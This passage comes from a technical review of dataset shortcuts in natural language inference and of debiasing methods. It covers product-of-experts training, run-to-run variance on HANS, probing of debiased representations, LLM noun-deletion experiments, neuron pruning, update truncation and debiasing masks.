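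Ghaddar and colleagues say that several settings worked about equally well, as long as the bias classifier was on layer 3 or 4, its threshold was at least 0.8 and the other threshold was 0.5. They also take the success of one configuration on three tasks as a sign that it may work on unknown data. This is reasonable, but HANS and PAWS both test word overlap, so the three tasks are not three independent checks. They tried no value below 0.5 for the second threshold, so a lower one might have worked better or worse. They also used early stopping without stating which data determined when training stopped.

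Researchers don't need to tune on the test data. Utama and colleagues chose their settings from the training data alone and gained five to eight points on HANS. A researcher could also tune on the challenge set for one artifact and report results on the set for another, which would be closer to the situation self-debiasing is meant for.

### Variation between runs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Between runs, they changed only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and on average a pair of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples.

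On HANS, the models' accuracy on the non-entailed pairs for the broadest overlap rule ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. No model scored above 4% on the misleading passive sentences.

A moved threshold can't easily explain this spread, because accuracy on the matching entailed pairs stayed between 93% and 98%. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, $d$ is at most 0.4 for the worst model and at least 1.6 for the best. So some runs of ordinary training produce a model that is better at telling the pairs apart, and MNLI accuracy doesn't show which ones. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work by Juneja and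 colleagues found that the better and worse models lie in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of low-loss weight settings separated by settings with higher loss. If debiasing mainly makes training more likely to end in the better basin, it would raise the average score even though some ordinary runs do equally well.

A single run, or the best of several, is therefore almost worthless as evidence on HANS, but averages are more reliable. The 100 runs imply a standard deviation of two to three points on HANS as a whole, so the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of one to two points. Gains of seven to nine points are much larger than this error, but most of the differences between debiasing methods are no larger than it.

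The uncertainty is larger for individual parts of HANS. In one comparison of five-run averages, accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs rose from 38.9% to 53.2% with confidence regularization. But the standard deviations were 18.8 and 14.2 points, so the 14-point gain has a standard error of about 10 points. Ghaddar and colleagues also report high variance between runs, which is hard to reconcile with their 0.2-point spread on HANS.

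### What remains in the representations

That comparison comes from *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, in which Mendelson and Belinkov tested whether debiasing removes an artifact from a model's internal vectors. They took BERT models trained with and without debiasing, removed the final classifier, and trained linear probes to detect artifacts from the CLS vector. Separate probes predicted whether all words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, whether the hypothesis is an unbroken part of the premise, and whether the hypothesis contains one of 27 negative words. Half of the examples for each probe had the property, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

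Probe accuracy alone can mislead, because a probe with enough training data may learn a pattern that is barely present in the vectors. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured how quickly the probe learns, with a procedure called online coding:

1. Train the probe on a small block of examples.
2. Let it predict the labels in the next block. Each label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gave to the right answer.
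3. Add that block to the training data, retrain the probe, and move on to the next block.
4. Add up the bits for the whole dataset, and divide the cost of guessing by this total. The result is the compression.

A compression of 1 means that the vectors did not help the probe. The overlap probe for MNLI had 18,542 training examples, and encoding their labels by guessing takes one bit per example. A compression of 3.2 reduces the total to about 5,800 bits, and 4.9 reduces it to about 3,800.

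The table shows the overlap results for models trained on MNLI.

| Training | Bias model | Compression | Probe accuracy (%) | HANS, non-entailed overlap pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | none | 1.9 | 77.4 | not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
| PoE | BERT-Tiny, frozen | 3.6 | 90.9 | 63.5 |
| Debiased focal | overlap features, trained jointly | 4.0 | 92.6 | 67.4 |
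| Confidence regularization | trained on a small sample | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 |
| Debiased focal | BERT-Tiny, trained jointly | 4.9 | 93.0 | 74.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning makes overlap easier to extract, and every debiasing method makes it easier still. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the debiasing by raising the exponent $\gamma$ in debiased focal loss from 1 to 4, compression rose as well. Lyu and colleagues also found that PoE made overlap easier to detect. Debiasing had little effect on how easily probes could extract most other linguistic properties, such as tense or the number of the subject, so the vectors don't become more informative about everything.

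The pattern is less consistent elsewhere. On FEVER, compression for negative words rose only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31. On SNLI, two of the debiased models had lower compression for overlap than the ordinary model. Mendelson and Belinkov also correlated compression with the gain on challenge data for seven combinations of artifact and dataset. Six correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, and the one for negative words on MNLI was −0.26. But each correlation was calculated from only six to eight models, and none would be significant at the 5% level by itself. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning and the experiment with $\gamma$ are better evidence.

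Mendelson and Belinkov's result shows that these methods don't work by erasing the artifact. The predictions may still not depend on it, because a model can encode information that it doesn't use. Encoding word overlap may even be necessary. To detect that "The doctor paid the actor" doesn't follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor", a model has to represent both that the words match and that their roles differ. Mendelson and Belinkov write that more extractable bias isn't necessarily bad. However, a new classifier trained on the debiased vectors, with data that contain the same artifact, could learn the shortcut more easily than before. Their experiments did not include the framework of Ghaddar and colleagues, so it is unknown whether its noise on attended tokens changes this.

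### Other artifacts and other datasets

A model that stops using one shortcut may start using another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) therefore ask, in *When and why does bias mitigation work?*, what models learn from debiasing, which is meant to teach them features that matter for the task. A higher score on a single challenge set can't show this. For example, when Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues debiased a model against hypothesis-only artifacts, its HANS score went down.

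Progress is uneven even within HANS, where all three rules involve overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. After PoE training with BERT-Tiny, BERT got 75% of the misleading pairs right for the broadest rule, but only 36% when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise and 54% when it was a complete grammatical unit within the premise.

*Learning from others' mistakes* tests transfer more widely. PoE training on SNLI had mixed effects across seven test sets, including SciTail, the GLUE diagnostic set and the hard part of SNLI. It raised accuracy by 4.6 points on a set about the roles that people and things play in a sentence, made almost no difference on two sets that test pronouns and paraphrases, and lowered it by 1.3 points on a set about added adjectives. The average change over all seven sets was about zero. Adding the ordinary loss produced an average gain of 0.9 points,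 but the researchers chose the weight of that loss separately for each set, using its development data.

PoE also did little for question answering. On SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, F1 fell from 88.7 to 83.1. On two versions with an added distractor sentence, F1 went from 54.0 to 54.9 and from 58.8 to 58.4. Adding the ordinary loss to PoE raised all three scores, to 86.5, 56.8 and 61.0. The researchers suspect that BERT-Tiny had learned more useful information on this task, so removing all of it did harm.

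Low transfer scores can have other causes, because a new dataset differs from the training data in topic, style and labeling rules as well as in its artifacts. Some transfer results are positive, such as the average gain of about one point that Utama and colleagues found across four NLI datasets. But this gain is much smaller than the gains on HANS, which suggests that much of the improvement on HANS is specific to the kind of sentence pair it contains.

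### Are all simple correlations spurious?

All these tests assume that researchers can tell a misleading pattern from a legitimate one. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a strict criterion. It argues that in tasks that require an understanding of language, no single feature should help predict the label by itself. The word "amazing" shouldn't make a review more likely to be positive, because negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning. In such a task, which the paper calls a competency problem, each of the $K$ labels has probability $1/K$ given any one feature, and any departure from that is an artifact.

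This gives a simple statistical test. If a word occurs in $n$ examples and a share $\hat p$ of them has a certain label, the test computes

$$z = \frac{\hat p - 1/K}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{K}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)/n}}$$

Suppose there are three labels and 36% of the examples containing a particular word are contradictions. If the word occurs in 100 examples, $z$ is about 0.6, which could easily be chance. If it occurs in 10,000, $z$ is about 5.7, which is very unlikely to be chance. In a large dataset, many ordinary words are likely to fail the test.

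Even weak correlations affect models. Utama and colleagues attached numbers to MNLI hypotheses, and in the weakest version of the experiment, the number matched the correct label in only 60% of the marked examples. After full training, BERT still scored 90.9% when the number matched the label and 78.5% when it didn't. The end-to-end framework's threshold could miss an artifact this weak.

But the strict criterion is better suited to testing understanding than to judging whether a model is good. Most reviews that contain "amazing" probably are positive, and a model that ignored this would do worse on real reviews, especially short or ambiguous ones. Utama and colleagues propose counting only links that shift at test time as biases, and by that definition "amazing" is harmless as long as people keep using it in the same way. "Not" in an MNLI hypothesis is a problem because its link to contradiction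 comes from crowd workers' habits, and there is no reason to expect that link to hold elsewhere.

The criterion is also hard to apply consistently. Even when no single word predicts the label, pairs of words still can, and when no pair does, groups of three can. Since the full text determines the label, removing every such correlation would leave nothing to learn. Deciding where to stop requires knowledge of the task.

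The experiments tend to favor keeping some of the simple correlations. Adding the ordinary loss back to PoE improved results on SQuAD and on the hard part of SNLI, and Amirkhani and Pilehvar found that BERT often handles supposedly biased examples differently from the bias model. A self-debiasing framework can't distinguish useful cues from misleading ones by itself, because a weak model learns both in the same way. The only way to tell them apart is to check which correlations still hold in the data people will use the model on.

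## Do these methods carry over to large language models?

Almost all results so far come from BERT-base or networks of similar size. Large language models (LLMs) have many times more parameters and can answer an NLI question from a written instruction without fine-tuning on MNLI. RoBERTa did better than BERT on HANS before any debiasing, so models might rely less on shortcuts as they improve.

### Deleting the nouns

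Models still do fairly well on MNLI when the input lacks words that a person would need. An LLM could manage this by using cues such as "not", or by remembering test items from its pre-training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried to separate the two explanations with eight LLMs. They deleted all the nouns from both sentences and measured how much of the above-chance accuracy survived:

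$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

$s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{pert}}$ are the accuracies before and after the deletion, and $c$ is chance accuracy. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, fell from 90.8% to 73.3% on MNLI. Chance is 33.3%, so it retained 40.0 of its 57.5 points above chance, or 70%.

The seven LLMs that answer directly kept 36–70% on MNLI but 14–29% on ANLI. ANLI is an NLI dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. Size made little difference, since the 7B version of OLMo 3 kept 68% on MNLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but this result comes from one model and 400 items per dataset.

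ANLI also uses different texts from MNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote a better comparison. They took premises from Wikipedia pages created after 1 September 2026, which none of the models can have seen. Two other LLMs wrote the hypotheses, either by following MNLI's instructions and examples or under rules that forbid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels, which left 168 MNLI-style and 148 cue-free items. (Another 52 items pair old and new versions of Wikipedia sentences.)

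The table gives accuracy on the intact items and the share $R$ that each model kept after the deletions.

| Model | Intact: MNLI-style / cue-free (%) | No nouns: MNLI-style / cue-free ($R$) | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI-style / cue-free ($R$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 / 97.3 | 72 / 47 | 49 / 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4 / 98.0 | 75 / 57 | 50 / 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2 / 94.6 | 73 / 54 | 59 / 74 |
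| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8 / 98.0 | 54 / 45 | 50 / 68 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2 / 94.6 | 60 / 51 | 56 / 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4 / 96.6 | 53 / 49 | 46 / 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2 / 93.2 | 52 / 37 | 42 / 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2 / 93.9 | 50 / 42 | not tested |

With nouns removed, every model retained more of its accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the others. With only nouns and verbs kept, which deletes "not", "never" and the other function words, all seven models tested retained less on the MNLI-style items. Memorization can't explain this, because the items are new. It also fails to explain the results on the old items. OLMo's pre-training data are public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could check which premises occur in them. They made 80 comparisons between items whose premises occur in the data and items whose premises don't. Only seven differences were statistically reliable, and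 they went in both directions.

Most of the new items have a label from only one volunteer. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues.

The experiment shows that LLMs can fall back on cues when the nouns are missing, which is a reasonable way to guess. When the text is intact, the cues seem to matter much less. The models scored only 0.8 to 5.0 points lower on the cue-free items than on the MNLI-style ones. On the original MNLI, OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6% on items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right and 87.4% on the rest. This gap is about 6 points, compared with 27 for ESIM in the 2018 study by Gururangan and colleagues, although the classifiers used to split the data were not identical. A direct test would need cues that point to the wrong label, as in HANS.

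The threshold problem that complicates HANS scores also affects LLMs. When nouns were removed from MNLI items, Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96% of them. For models whose answer scores were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all items before choosing the highest-scoring answer. The correction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retained share on MNLI from 22% to 49%.

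### Shortcuts as small programs

A cue can predict the label in a dataset without influencing a particular model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test for that influence with a pipeline in which LLMs propose and check the shortcuts. The classifiers under test are BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, so the results say nothing directly about shortcuts in LLMs. But the procedure needs only a model's label probabilities and could in principle run on a larger one. For MNLI it works as follows:

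1. GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for a sentence pair. One program checks whether the hypothesis contains a word such as "not", "never" or "didn't".
2. The programs run on 5,000 examples. A pattern stays if it raises the odds of some label by a factor of at least 1.5, and does so again on a separate part of the data. After removing near-duplicates, Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten best of 625 proposals.
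3. For each pattern, they check whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different label.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern and preserve the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second LLM, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. The pattern counts as a shortcut if its removal lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

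Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing the pattern "more than two shared words" had the largest effect, lowering the probability of entailment by 15 points. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8 points.

The pattern that failed the test on both models pairs a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. It raises the odds of contradiction tenfold. Whether it affects the models is better described as undecided, because the test used only 27 edited examples and, by Ravuru and Srivastava's own estimate, had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The average drop was 7.4 points, almost the same as for negation, which passed with 421 examples. Ravuru and Srivastava take the failure as a sign that a strong correlation need not affect a model.

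The edits are another source of error. Removing word overlap means rewording much of a sentence, which may make the entailment harder to recognize for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits across MNLI and CivilComments and found that 94 kept the right label.

GPT-4o's training data probably also included descriptions of MNLI's artifacts, so its proposals of overlap and negation are weak evidence that it would find artifacts nobody has described.

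The patterns can provide a bias model for the familiar debiasing losses. A version of PoE that also reweights examples by label and pattern raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three seeds. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected LLM answers, and found that length and formatting often predict which answer is preferred. They did not test whether any model relies on these features.

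### Training losses for large models

Experiments that fine-tune a large generative model against a bias model are hard to find. This is true of full fine-tuning and of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. The nearest work on LLMs uses other means:

- *RAZOR* (2024) rewrites the training text to weaken the link between surface features and labels. It reports gains of 3.5% on FEVER and 6.5% on MNLI and SNLI over earlier methods.
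- *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models* (2024) derives bias patterns from MNLI and tests whether they help to debias LLMs on HANS.
- *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) looks for dataset biases automatically. It reports better scores on HANS and PAWS than ordinary fine-tuning, with no loss on in-distribution data, and finds that RAZOR lowers the PAWS score.
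- *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) separates the events in a problem from its reasoning structure. With 100 training samples, it reports that models of about 3 billion parameters outperform both ordinary fine-tuning and larger LLMs.

All four have the same goal as self-debiasing, but none shows whether a weak model's confidence is a useful training signal for an LLM.

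The losses would be easy to apply to an LLM. It assigns probabilities to the words "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", and PoE can multiply these by a bias model's probabilities. The extra computation shouldn't be an obstacle either. Mathew ran each example through the bias model once to compute the example's weight, and training on SNLI took about three hours on one graphics card with or without debiasing. That bias model was as large as the main one, so a small classifier next to a 7B model would add proportionally less computation.

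An LLM learns much of what it knows about the task, and apparently some of its shortcuts, during pre-training. Reweighting the fine-tuning data changes what the model learns from them, but it may not remove a shortcut the model already has.

The end-to-end framework of Ghaddar and colleagues might also lose its main safeguard, which is to give less weight in the bias classifier's loss to examples that are hard for the main model. Qwen3.8-27B gets 88.9% of MNLI right before any fine-tuning, so most examples would probably get full weight from the first batch. The bias classifier could then learn the task instead of the shortcut, as it did on FEVER without this weighting. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a stricter threshold or a lower layer for the bias classifier might prevent the problem.

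### Pruning the neurons behind confident answers

There is more post-hoc work on generative models. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) assume that a model's confident answers partly depend on mechanisms that suit one dataset and don't generalize. They look for the neurons that contribute most to the model's top answer and remove some of them.

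Each layer of these LLMs contains a block in which "gate" neurons control how much of another signal passes through. Ali and colleagues score every gate neuron with integrated gradients, a technique for dividing a model's output among the parts that produced it. Let $M_q(w)$ be the highest logit that the model gives to any word after question $q$ when neuron $j$ has the weight $w$, and let $w_j$ be the neuron's actual weight. The score is

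$$s_j(q) = \int_0^{w_j} M_q'(w)\,dw$$

The integral adds up the logit's sensitivity to the weight as the weight moves from zero to its actual value. If only this neuron changes, the result is the top logit with the neuron minus the top logit when the neuron's weight is zero. If those logits are 12.0 and 11.4, the score is 0.6. Ali and colleagues average the scores over ten examples.

Scoring the 352,256 gate neurons of LLaMA2-7B-chat takes about four seconds per example, whereas causal mediation analysis took up to 12 hours on BERT-base. Four seconds is too short to test each neuron separately, so the implementation probably scales many weights at once and divides their joint effect among them. This would make the scores less exact for single neurons.

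A high score doesn't mean that a neuron is harmful, since correct answers need strong neurons too. Ali and colleagues therefore search for a layer where pruning helps:

1. Pick one layer and set its highest-scoring 5% of gate neurons to zero.
2. Measure accuracy on the ten examples, then repeat with 10%, 15% and so on, up to at least 40%.
3. Do the same for every other layer, and keep the combination of layer and pruning rate with the highest accuracy.

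The ranking needs no labels, but the search does, because it measures accuracy. The search also has to choose among at least 256 combinations for a 32-layer model, and many must tie because accuracy on ten examples can take only 11 values. Even so, the choice seems to carry over to test data. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset, the chosen layer reduced the errors on the ten examples from two to none, and the test error fell from about 11% to 6.5%. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, pruning raised LLaMA3.1-8B's accuracy from 75.2% to an average of 82.9% over five random draws of ten examples, with a standard deviation of 0.65.

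| Model | NLI (%) | MMLU (%) | SST-2 (%) | BoolQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 63.1 → 63.8 | 44.9 → 49.7 | 88.6 → 93.5 | 70.5 → 78.1 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.3 → 61.0 | 63.5 → 66.8 | 88.9 → 92.1 | 75.2 → 82.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 66.7 → 69.6 | 60.7 → 62.7 | 88.0 → 92.4 | 86.1 → 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.7 → 70.5 | 70.2 → 74.6 | 87.6 → 90.4 | 82.0 → 84.4 |

Accuracy rose in every case, including on MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects. Pruning random neurons changed these scores by less than a point. On NLI, LLaMA2 gained only 0.67 points, slightly less than it did with three methods that adjust the model's activations instead. The other three models gained 1.7 to 4.8 points. For comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on the whole training set brought LLaMA2 to 90.1% on NLI.

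None of this shows that the models rely less on shortcuts. The test sets come from the same source as the ten examples, so an artifact that helps on the examples also helps on the test sets. A change that made a model give more weight to "not" in the hypothesis would raise its NLI accuracy, and the search might well select it. Ordinary BERT does well on MNLI and badly on HANS, so a model can have high task accuracy and still rely heavily on shortcuts.

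Pruning could also work by correcting a preference for one answer. An LLM that says "yes" too often on BoolQ would improve if the pruned neurons had favored "yes", even if it understood the passages no better. Ali and colleagues report no results by label and no test on HANS or a similar challenge set. Pruning worked better with neurons found on examples the model gets right (85.3% on BoolQ) than with those found on its errors (79.8%). NeuronTune assumes that misleading neurons can be identified from errors, so the two methods may be removing different things.

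### Truncating the fine-tuning update

Instead of searching for neurons, Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, edit the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. For each weight matrix, they subtract the original from the fine-tuned version and decompose the difference:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

This is the singular value decomposition. Each component responds to one direction $v_i$ in the layer's input and writes to one direction $u_i$ in its output. The singular value $\sigma_i$ gives its strength, and the components run from strongest to weakest. Sun and Troitskii keep the first $k$ and add them back to the original weights:

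$$\widetilde W = W_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

$\widetilde W$ is the fine-tuned matrix when it includes all components and the original matrix when it includes none. Sun and Troitskii suspect that fine-tuning stores broadly useful patterns in the strong components and less consistent patterns, including shortcuts, in the weak ones.

Truncation was tested on three instruction-following models, with 0.5, 1 and 7 billion parameters, after fine-tuning all their weights on MNLI, FEVER, QQP and CivilComments. Shortcut use was measured as accuracy on examples where the shortcut helps minus accuracy on those where it misleads. Truncation reduced this gap in all 12 pairs of model and dataset, by 23% for the 1B model on MNLI and by up to 68% for the 0.5B model on CivilComments. Accuracy fell by less than two points. The abstract mentions a fivefold reduction, which would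 be 80%, but 68% is about threefold.

For each pair, these figures use the setting that reduced the gap most within the two-point limit. That setting kept between 5% and 20% of the components. Because it was chosen using the same measurements, the results look somewhat better than they would on new data. This choice also weakens the claim that the method needs no group labels, since the truncation itself doesn't use them but measuring the gap to decide how much to truncate does.

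Two controls on CivilComments suggest that the effect of a low-rank version of the update depends on which components it keeps. Keeping only the weakest components destroyed accuracy faster than it closed the gap, and keeping a random selection gave intermediate results.

The main rival explanation is that truncation partly undoes the fine-tuning. The original model never learned the dataset's artifacts, so moving back toward it should reduce the gap. Suppose the gap is 2 points in the original model and 20 after fine-tuning. Moving halfway back to the original model would leave a gap of 11 points, a 45% reduction, well within the reported range. Accuracy might hardly change if the last part of the update mostly makes the model more confident in answers it already gets right.

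Truncation removes a large part of the update. The best settings kept at most 20% of the update's components, but 73–78% are needed to account for 90% of its squared size.

Sun and Troitskii show the return to the base model in an experiment where they added a marker to every negative film review in a training set, so that the fine-tuned model relied on it. On test reviews where the marker was uninformative, the model scored 51% and had a gap of 83 points. Keeping 5% of the components brought accuracy to 87% and the gap to about 4 points, close to the base model's 88% and 0. They regard this as a special case, because with the marker present the model had nothing else to learn from fine-tuning. On the natural datasets, the gap shrank while accuracy stayed level, which they read as selective removal of the shortcut. But they acknowledge that each of the 12 results could reflect selective removal,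 partial reversion or both.

Sun and Troitskii did not compare truncation with the simple control of multiplying the whole update by a constant between 0 and 1, which moves the model toward its base without favoring any component. If truncation closed more of the gap than this scaling at the same accuracy, the order of the components would have to be the reason.

The researchers compared truncation with LoRA on CivilComments, using ranks from 16 to 256. At equal accuracy, LoRA left a larger gap than truncation in all three models, though its disadvantage was smaller in larger models. They conclude that LoRA forces the task and the shortcut into the same few components. They did not truncate the LoRA updates, so it is unclear whether truncation would help the many users who fine-tune LLMs only with adapters.

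## How does self-debiasing compare with neuron-level mitigation?

Self-debiasing trains a new model, while neuron-level mitigation edits one that is already trained. Most studies test only one of these approaches, each with its own baseline and test data. A fair comparison would use the same bias model for both and vary only whether researchers retrain the network or edit it. *Debiasing Masks* (Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) comes closest. It compares retraining BERT-base with searching for a debiasing mask, which specifies the weights to set to zero in an already fine-tuned BERT-base model.

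### Retraining and masking with the same bias models

Both bias models come from the self-debiasing literature. One is a copy of BERT-base trained for five epochs on a small sample (2,000 examples for MNLI, 500 for the other tasks). The other is BERT-Tiny, trained on the full dataset. Meissner and colleagues use a focal loss, implemented as example reweighting.

They find the mask with movement pruning, which gives every weight $W_{ij}$ a trainable score $s_{ij}$. The network uses a weight only if its score is above a threshold $\tau$:

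$$\widetilde W_{ij} = m_{ij}\,W_{ij}, \qquad m_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_{ij} > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Movement pruning normally trains the weights along with the scores. Here the weights stay frozen and only the scores change. With plain gradient descent, the update is

$$s_{ij} \leftarrow s_{ij} - \eta\, W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \widetilde W_{ij}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, 0.1 in this study. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is 0.2. A positive gradient means that a smaller weight would reduce the loss, so the score falls by $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.01$. With a gradient of −0.2, it would rise by the same amount. Biased examples count for little in $L$, so a weight that mainly serves the shortcut should lose score over time. A penalty on high scores stops the search from simply keeping every weight.

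The mask acts on weights rather than whole neurons, so it can remove some of a neuron's incoming weights (typically 768 or more in BERT-base) and keep the rest. Although the resulting mask is post-hoc, finding it is a form of training that takes 12 epochs on the full labeled dataset with a bias model and a debiasing loss.

The table shows percentages averaged over five seeds. "Negated entailments" are MNLI validation pairs labeled entailment even though the hypothesis contains a word such as "not".

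| Model | MNLI | HANS | Negated entailments | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric | QQP | PAWS | PAWS, non-duplicates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT-base | 84.4 | 62.0 | 78.5 | 85.7 | 64.1 | 92.1 | 44.3 | 23.4 |
| Mask, ordinary loss | 83.2 | 64.2 | 77.9 | 84.7 | 63.3 | 90.9 | 37.6 | 16.4 |
| Retrained, small-sample bias model | 81.0 | 67.1 | 74.8 | 86.5 | 65.1 | failed | failed | failed |
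| Mask, small-sample bias model | 81.9 | 68.7 | 75.6 | 84.6 | 64.9 | failed | failed | failed |
| Retrained, BERT-Tiny | 83.0 | 67.8 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 65.8 | 88.8 | 43.5 | 27.2 |
| Mask, BERT-Tiny | 82.2 | 67.9 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 63.4 | 89.6 | 44.3 | 28.6 |

On HANS, masking does as well as retraining. Its 1.6-point lead with the small-sample bias model is within the variation between seeds. On FEVER, retraining is better both in distribution and on the symmetric set, where the BERT-Tiny mask scores below ordinary BERT.

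The PAWS result is weaker than the last column suggests. The BERT-Tiny mask raises accuracy on the non-duplicates by 5.2 points but doesn't change accuracy on the whole set, so it must lose about as many correct answers on the duplicates as it gains on the non-duplicates.

The mask trained with the ordinary loss serves as a control. It gains 2.2 points on HANS, about a third of what the debiasing masks gain, so part of their improvement comes from pruning or the extra training rather than from the bias model. On PAWS, pruning with the ordinary loss considerably lowers performance.

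All four self-debiased MNLI models score 3 to 6 points lower on the negated entailments. This is surprising, because negation is one of the artifacts that BERT-Tiny is known to pick up. But this test contains only entailments, so a model that predicts "entailment" less often than before loses points whether or not it relies on "not". Predicting "entailment" less often would also raise the HANS score.

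Meissner and colleagues also made a mask with a hypothesis-only bias model and PoE. It scored 79.0% on the negated entailments, only 0.6 points above ordinary BERT, and its HANS score of 64.3% matched pruning with the ordinary loss. Different masks can therefore affect different artifacts, although the evidence that this one corrects the negation shortcut is weak.

### Do the two approaches add up?

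Training-time debiasing did not completely remove the shortcut from the BERT models that Sae Lim and colleagues tested, so neuron-level mitigation still had something to correct. They applied their causal mediation analysis to models trained with reweighting, PoE or a debiasing mask. In all of them, the neurons with the largest natural indirect effects were again in the last layers. The effects were smaller overall than in ordinary BERT but had not disappeared.

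They then applied both of their corrections, neuron masking and gradient unlearning, to the debiased models. The next table shows HANS accuracy in percent, with the separation $d$ between entailed and non-entailed pairs in brackets. The separation is estimated from the overall accuracy and the accuracy gap between the two labels, both of which Sae Lim and colleagues report.

| Training | No correction | With neuron masking | With gradient unlearning |
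|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.4 (1.26) | 64.1 (1.05) | 62.4 (1.28) |
| Reweighting | 62.0 (1.29) | 65.9 (1.21) | 65.1 (1.29) |
| PoE | 63.5 (1.35) | 68.1 (1.25) | 66.3 (1.33) |
| Debiasing mask | 66.8 (1.60) | 69.8 (1.31) | 70.1 (1.52) |

The accuracy gains are nearly additive. PoE alone gains 4.1 points, neuron masking alone gains 4.7, and together they gain 8.8. The other combinations come within two points of the sum of their separate gains.

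Neuron masking lowers the separation estimate $d$ in every row, so its extra accuracy seems to come from answering "entailment" less often, not from telling the pairs apart better. Gradient unlearning leaves $d$ about the same, except for a small drop on the debiasing mask. The training-time methods all raise $d$, and the debiasing mask raises it most. These estimates are rough and pool the three HANS rules. The effect of training-time debiasing also depends on the bias model, since PoE with BERT-Tiny lowered $d$ in *Learning from others' mistakes*.

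The MNLI results fit the same explanation. Adding neuron masking to the debiasing mask lowers accuracy by 2.6 points and widens the gap between entailment and the other labels from 2 to 12 points.

On PAWS, combining the methods raises macro F1 from 31.9 for ordinary BERT to as much as 54.4, the score with a debiasing mask and gradient unlearning. Some of this gain is a shift between labels. Sae Lim and colleagues note that neuron masking sharply raised F1 for non-paraphrases but not for paraphrases. On FEVER Symmetric, no combination beats ordinary BERT by more than about one point.

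None of these models was self-debiased. The bias models targeted word overlap, except on FEVER, where they used only the claim. The neuron analysis targeted closely related artifacts. A self-debiased model might retain different weaknesses, so it is unknown whether the gains would also add up for such a model.

### Why raw scores cannot be ranked

Ghaddar and colleagues report that BERT-base scores 55.1% on FEVER Symmetric after ordinary fine-tuning, while Wang, Wang and colleagues report 64.4% in their study of DeRC, the residual-connection method. Most of the difference is because the studies used different versions of the test set.

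On the dataset's download page, Schuster, Shah and colleagues split the newer version, which has additional cases, into 708 development pairs and 712 test pairs, so researchers can tune methods without using the test pairs. Ordinary BERT scores about seven points higher on this version. In *Mind the Trade-off*, for example, the same models score 57.9% on version 1 and 64.4% on version 2.

Ghaddar et al. state that they used version 1. Utama et al., Meissner et al., and Wang, Wang et al. don't name a version, but they probably used version 2, given their baselines of 63.1%, 64.1% and 64.4%.

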